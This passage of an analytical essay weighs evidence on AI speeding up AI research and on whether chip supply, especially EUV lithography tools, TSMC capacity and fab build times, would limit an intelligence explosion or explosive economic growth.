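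METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence about AI's contribution, and is the source of the finding Patel cited, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

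Another possible cause is a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic might simply have had the same gain a year or so later. If so, further acceleration should not follow, as it would under the other explanation, but one doubling in speed is not enough to tell which is right.

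Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, that would not settle the value of ρ. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. With equal weights in the formula, this could mean that labour had grown threefold relative to compute if ρ = −0.2, or nearly sixfold if ρ = −1. Without a good measure of how much labour AI has added, the result is consistent with both values of ρ. A threefold speed-up would be more informative, because ρ = −1 allows a speed-up of at most twofold.

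Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reached a similar view without these calculations. He thought the findings were evidence against the most extreme bottlenecks, where extra labour barely helps, but that they did not test the moderate ones he found more plausible. He still thought an explosion could "go either way". METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months but was not confident about this, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

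Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It attributed one unusually strong model to more compute and investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The October report suggests that automating code may not speed up research by much, but it cannot show whether scarce compute was the reason. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would reconcile his remark with the report.

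None of these companies had a fixed stock of chips, and some algorithms help much more in larger training runs. If researchers find such an algorithm but cannot scale up, they lose much of its benefit, so past software progress may overstate what is possible on fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agreed with the argument but expected the effect to be small. He guessed that companies compare their algorithms every few months, too short a time for growth in training compute to inflate the gains much. He asked AI companies to publish the data that would test this.

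Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, so it isn't independent evidence of acceleration. They are also mainly forecasting when research labour will become abundant, and a low ceiling could still limit progress after that. But if they are right about the date, a fab begun in late 2026 would still be years from full output when that AI arrived.

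## How fast chip production and the economy could expand

Shulman was right to think that TSMC's 2023 forecast for AI chips was too low. TSMC had expected them to bring in a percentage of its revenue in the teens within five years. AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI work in data centres, brought in a high-teens percentage in 2025, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC may not have counted the same chips both times, but it reached the top of its five-year range in about two years. It now expects revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, compared with about 25% for the whole company. At those rates, a share of 18% in 2025 would grow to about 45% in 2029.

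TSMC's AI revenue rose from roughly $4 billion (6% of $70 billion) to $22 billion (18% of $122 billion). AI's share tripled while total revenue grew 1.7-fold, so most of the increase came from a change in what TSMC makes, as Shulman predicted. But TSMC did not take the capacity away from phones. Its smartphone revenue rose 11% in 2025, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 48%.

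Shulman's count of chips was less accurate. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that existing fabs made "tens of millions of advanced GPUs per year". Three years later, Nvidia was selling millions of its newest AI chips a year, according to Dylan Patel (no relation), who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the supply of chips and data centres (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, March 2026). In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated that the world would add enough chips and data centres in 2026 to use about 30 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is 15 million chips. Shulman's figure was therefore too high for AI chips in 2023 but had become roughly right by 2026.

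Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Dylan Patel said that the AI chips going into data centres in 2026 did three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. He expected the world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. An increase from 30 in 2026 to 70 in 2028 would be growth of about 53% a year, before counting better performance per watt. TSMC expects its revenue to grow 25% a year. Better designs and a larger share of wafers for AI chips would have to make up the difference, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

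Older chips have also gained value, which supports Shulman's point that better software improves every chip already installed. Dylan Patel put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and said that some AI labs had recently agreed to rent them for as much as $2.40 an hour. H100s have gained value because they can produce more and better text with GPT-5.4 than they could with GPT-4, and because labs cannot get enough new chips.

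### What redirection has left

By March 2026, Dylan Patel thought that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs. Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker. TSMC's accounts suggest that he was exaggerating slightly. Smartphones still provided 22% of its revenue in the second quarter, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In the third quarter, they provided 21% and high-performance computing provided 68%, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

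If TSMC stopped making phone chips and gave all of that capacity to high-performance computing, its output in that category would rise by about 31%. That would supply about six months of growth if the world goes from adding 30 gigawatts in 2026 to 50 in 2027, as Dylan Patel expects. The category also includes PC processors and chips for games consoles, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter* (2025) points out, so a little more capacity could be moved to AI. But AI agents need ordinary processors too, so not all of that capacity is spare.

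Further growth therefore depends on new capacity, and TSMC is building a lot of it. It raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with the $41 billion it spent in 2025, and had nearly 20 fabs under construction in October. It also announced another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张. But C.C. Wei said demand was still far ahead of supply and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

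### The limit set by EUV tools

Dylan Patel expects ASML to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He reasons that a gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's 2026 generation, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory, and that an EUV tool must expose each 3 nm wafer about 20 times.

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| EUV exposures for the 3 nm wafers (55,000 × 20) | 1.1 million |
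| Exposures including 5 nm and memory wafers | about 2 million |
| Exposures one tool makes in a year (75 an hour, running 90% of the time) | about 590,000 |
| Tools needed to make one gigawatt of chips a year | about 3.5 |
| Tools in the world by 2030 | about 700 |
| Most AI chips those tools could make in a year | 200 gigawatts |

The 700 tools include the 250 to 300 that chipmakers already had. He expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 a year by 2030.

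This limit allows fast growth at first. Going from 30 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2030 would mean growth of about 60% a year, not counting improvements in what each gigawatt can do. After that, if AI already had every tool, another 100 tools a year would add only 14%. A supply chain growing at that rate could not make enough chips for Shulman's machine economy, which doubles every few months.

This estimate is rough. It overstates the limit by assuming AI gets every EUV tool in the world, but it also ignores improvements in the tools, which would raise the limit. It is also hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's claim that AI has no capacity left to take from phones and PCs. By the same calculation, the tools that existed at the start of 2026 could have made 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year, more than twice what the world was adding. Older, slower tools may explain part of the difference,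 but other products must still be using many of the exposures.

TSMC said in July that it saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because it works with its tool suppliers well in advance. This is compatible with Dylan Patel's view that tools will become the constraint around 2028, since TSMC's plans may be much smaller than AI companies would like. ASML's customers were already planning orders for 2028 and beyond, which also fits his view.

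Dylan Patel's comments suggest that the figure of 100 tools a year could rise if suppliers tried to expand very fast, which he said they had not done. Each tool has about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and he guessed that fewer than a thousand people at the German firm Carl Zeiss work on making them. Earlier in 2026, Zeiss did not think it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 tools a year, but by the time of Patel's later interview it did. He thought $10 billion for Zeiss would change things, but that someone would have to do the same for every company in the supply chain, which he did not expect in the next few years.

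Dwarkesh Patel found this hard to believe, because the returns would be so large. He estimated that $6 billion of spending on fabs creates the capacity to make one gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year. The first gigawatt would earn for five years, the second for four and so on, for a five-year total of $1.5 trillion. Dylan Patel replied that this money must also pay for data centres, power and research. He agreed that suppliers would eventually expand, but thought the signal would take a long time to reach them. That supports Shulman's view that caution causes much of the delay. It also shows that high returns do not remove the caution quickly, at least while people run the companies.

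### Using older fabs

Chipmakers could get around the EUV limit by using older fabs, which can make 7 nm chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. ASML sells many more DUV machines than EUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. He pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second, and that the much newer B100 is only about three times as fast when both use the same number format.

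Dylan Patel answered that comparing chips by raw speed misses most of the gap in performance. A large model runs on many chips that have to exchange data. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. A model needs more chips if they are weaker, so more of its data has to cross the slow links. When serving some large models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the older Hopper generation by about 20 times.

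However, he also said that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node, so this 20-fold gap comes from design rather than smaller transistors. Engineers could bring some of those design improvements to 7 nm, though he thought others would be impossible there. Old fabs are therefore a poor substitute but still have some use, and Dylan Patel accepted that companies might use them if computing power became valuable enough. TSMC's share of this capacity is modest, since 7 nm chips provided only 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

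### Whether AGI could speed up the fabs

All of these limits assume that people do the work, but an engineer who develops AI models for a chip fab in the United States estimates that AGI would change them very little. Over the next two or three years, output of advanced chips would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year, compared with 14% without AGI. After three years at the top rate, the world would be making only about 12% more advanced chips than it would without AGI.

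Chip factories take a long time to build and bring into full production, mostly for physical reasons. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a small change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Some defects appear only in volume production, so engineers have to make real wafers, study the failures and try again. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next one. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment needs weeks or months of testing.

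Shulman's much more optimistic answer assumes AI with superhuman skill at every stage of the supply chain, including the factories that make the tools, and enormous profits to pay for expansion. The engineer imagined AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and considered humanoid robots mainly as replacements for technicians in fabs that are already highly automated. The engineer also considered a shorter period of two or three years. Most of the extra chips in that time would have to come from fabs that companies had already started, so one should expect a small effect even if Shulman is right about the following decade.

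Shulman and the engineer disagree about how much trial and error the physical work needs. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI could run many experiments in parallel, plan them better and replace some with simulations. The engineer doubts that anyone could simulate the defects well enough. The engineer's experience counts for a lot on this narrow point, but the engineer admits that the estimate of a 20% to 30% faster growth rate is a guess. A good test would be whether AI helps ASML raise output from about 65 EUV tools a year to more than 200 within two years. Success would suggest that organisation had been the main obstacle.

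### Which gains need new fabs

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops that the word "hardware" tends to run together. AI can write better AI software, design better chips and chip-making technology, or, with robots, build more fabs. Forethought's rough figures for each loop were:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
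| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Updating fabs and making the chips: many months | 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new fabs: years | 80% | about 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth |

These are the chances that progress would speed up rather than slow down once AI did all the work in that loop, leaving aside regulation and conflict. They are higher than Forethought's odds of a software intelligence explosion because acceleration is a much weaker requirement. Forethought put the chance at 90% with all three loops running.

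Chip production is the slowest feedback loop but the most likely to produce explosive growth, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories as long as there are enough raw materials, while better algorithms get harder to find. If software progress stalls, the need to build fabs would delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up until AI's effective compute doubles within months.

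The middle loop is the most useful for Shulman's reply, because it gets more computation from the same number of fabs. But it may be slower than the table suggests. TSMC says that developing a new process node, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Better chip designs for existing nodes avoid most of that wait. Forethought estimated that current chip technology could improve about a hundredfold, and that the rest of the millionfold improvement would depend on new kinds of chips.

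*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives dates for a slow version of this story. In its forecast, AI automates the building of its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in 2028–2032, but it still learns slowly because each new skill requires training another model. Around 2032, limits such as the supply of EUV tools and skilled workers slow the growth of computing power. Robots become widely useful in 2030–2034, and after three to five years of converting factories, a robot-run industry matches human industry by 2034–2039. If it then doubles every year, ten doublings make it about a thousand times larger by 2044–2050.

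The author means this as an upper bound on how long a takeoff could take, and gives a 50% chance that one happens by 2032, before computing growth slows. The long delay depends on nobody finding a much better way for AI to learn, even with all the chips the world will have by then, and on the number of robots doubling only once a year. If it doubled every three months, the thousandfold increase would take two and a half years instead of ten.

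### From capable AI to a larger economy

Better software could make AI far more capable without any new chip factories, but the economy would not necessarily grow as fast. People also want houses, food and medical care, which AI has to produce in the physical world. The economist Charles Jones argues that growth depends on the "weak links" in production. If an economy needs many different tasks, the slowest ones limit its output, however quickly AI does the others.

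The formula used earlier for research can show how large the effect might be. It assumes here that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while the rest do not improve. If the improved tasks account for half of the economy, total output only doubles. If they account for 90%, it rises tenfold, and if they account for 99%, a hundredfold. A tenfold rise over nine years would be growth of about 29% a year, close to the 30% that researchers such as Tom Davidson call explosive. Weak links are therefore a powerful argument against fast growth from AI that can do half of all work, but a much weaker one against fast growth from AGI with good robots.

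Shulman's answer to economists is similar. He said that if AI could not improve 1% of the economy, that part would grow to 99% as everything else became cheap, but people would by then be consuming at least a hundred times as much. He added that machines had already transformed farming, once most of the economy, and that the world had become hundreds of times richer even though other work then became the bottleneck. In his experience, economists who rejected explosive growth were often assuming, without saying so, that AI would fail at many jobs.

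Shulman recommended a 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They quantitatively tested several of the objections they had heard most often from economists. On Shulman's reading, it was hard to find plausible values that would prevent explosive growth. For weak links to prevent it, for example, people would have to care very little about having far more of the things AI can produce.

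The underlying argument comes from standard growth models, in which people invest in machines until there are too many for the available workers. Extra machines then bring little return, and growth slows. If machines can do the workers' jobs, investment also increases the supply of labour, so this limit disappears. Growth continues until something else runs short, such as energy, materials or time.

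Making the machines still takes factories. In 2023 Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel that the world made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. He thought the car industry could instead produce a billion human-sized robots a year, judging by weight. At 1,500 kg a car, that allows 90 kg for each robot, so his estimate is about right by weight, although a robot's hands are much harder to make than most car parts. He cited the Second World War as a precedent, when American industry converted to military production over several years without AI. In the meantime, AI would guide human workers through phones and headsets.

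Shulman expected the number of robots to double in less than a year at first, and later within months. He recognised that growing this fast would raise costs, because a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in about one, making the capital cost of each robot roughly ten times higher. He thought that mass production, better technology and the removal of most wages would offset this increase.

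The plan also needs chips, which car factories cannot make. Dylan Patel's limit of 200 gigawatts a year would allow 100 million AI chips at 2 kilowatts each, or one for every ten of Shulman's robots. That might be enough, because simple movements need much less computation than a human brain provides, and each chip would be several times as fast as an H100. But the robots would compete for chips with the AI that was supposed to design them. By its third or fourth doubling, the robot industry would need either much more efficient software or many more fabs.
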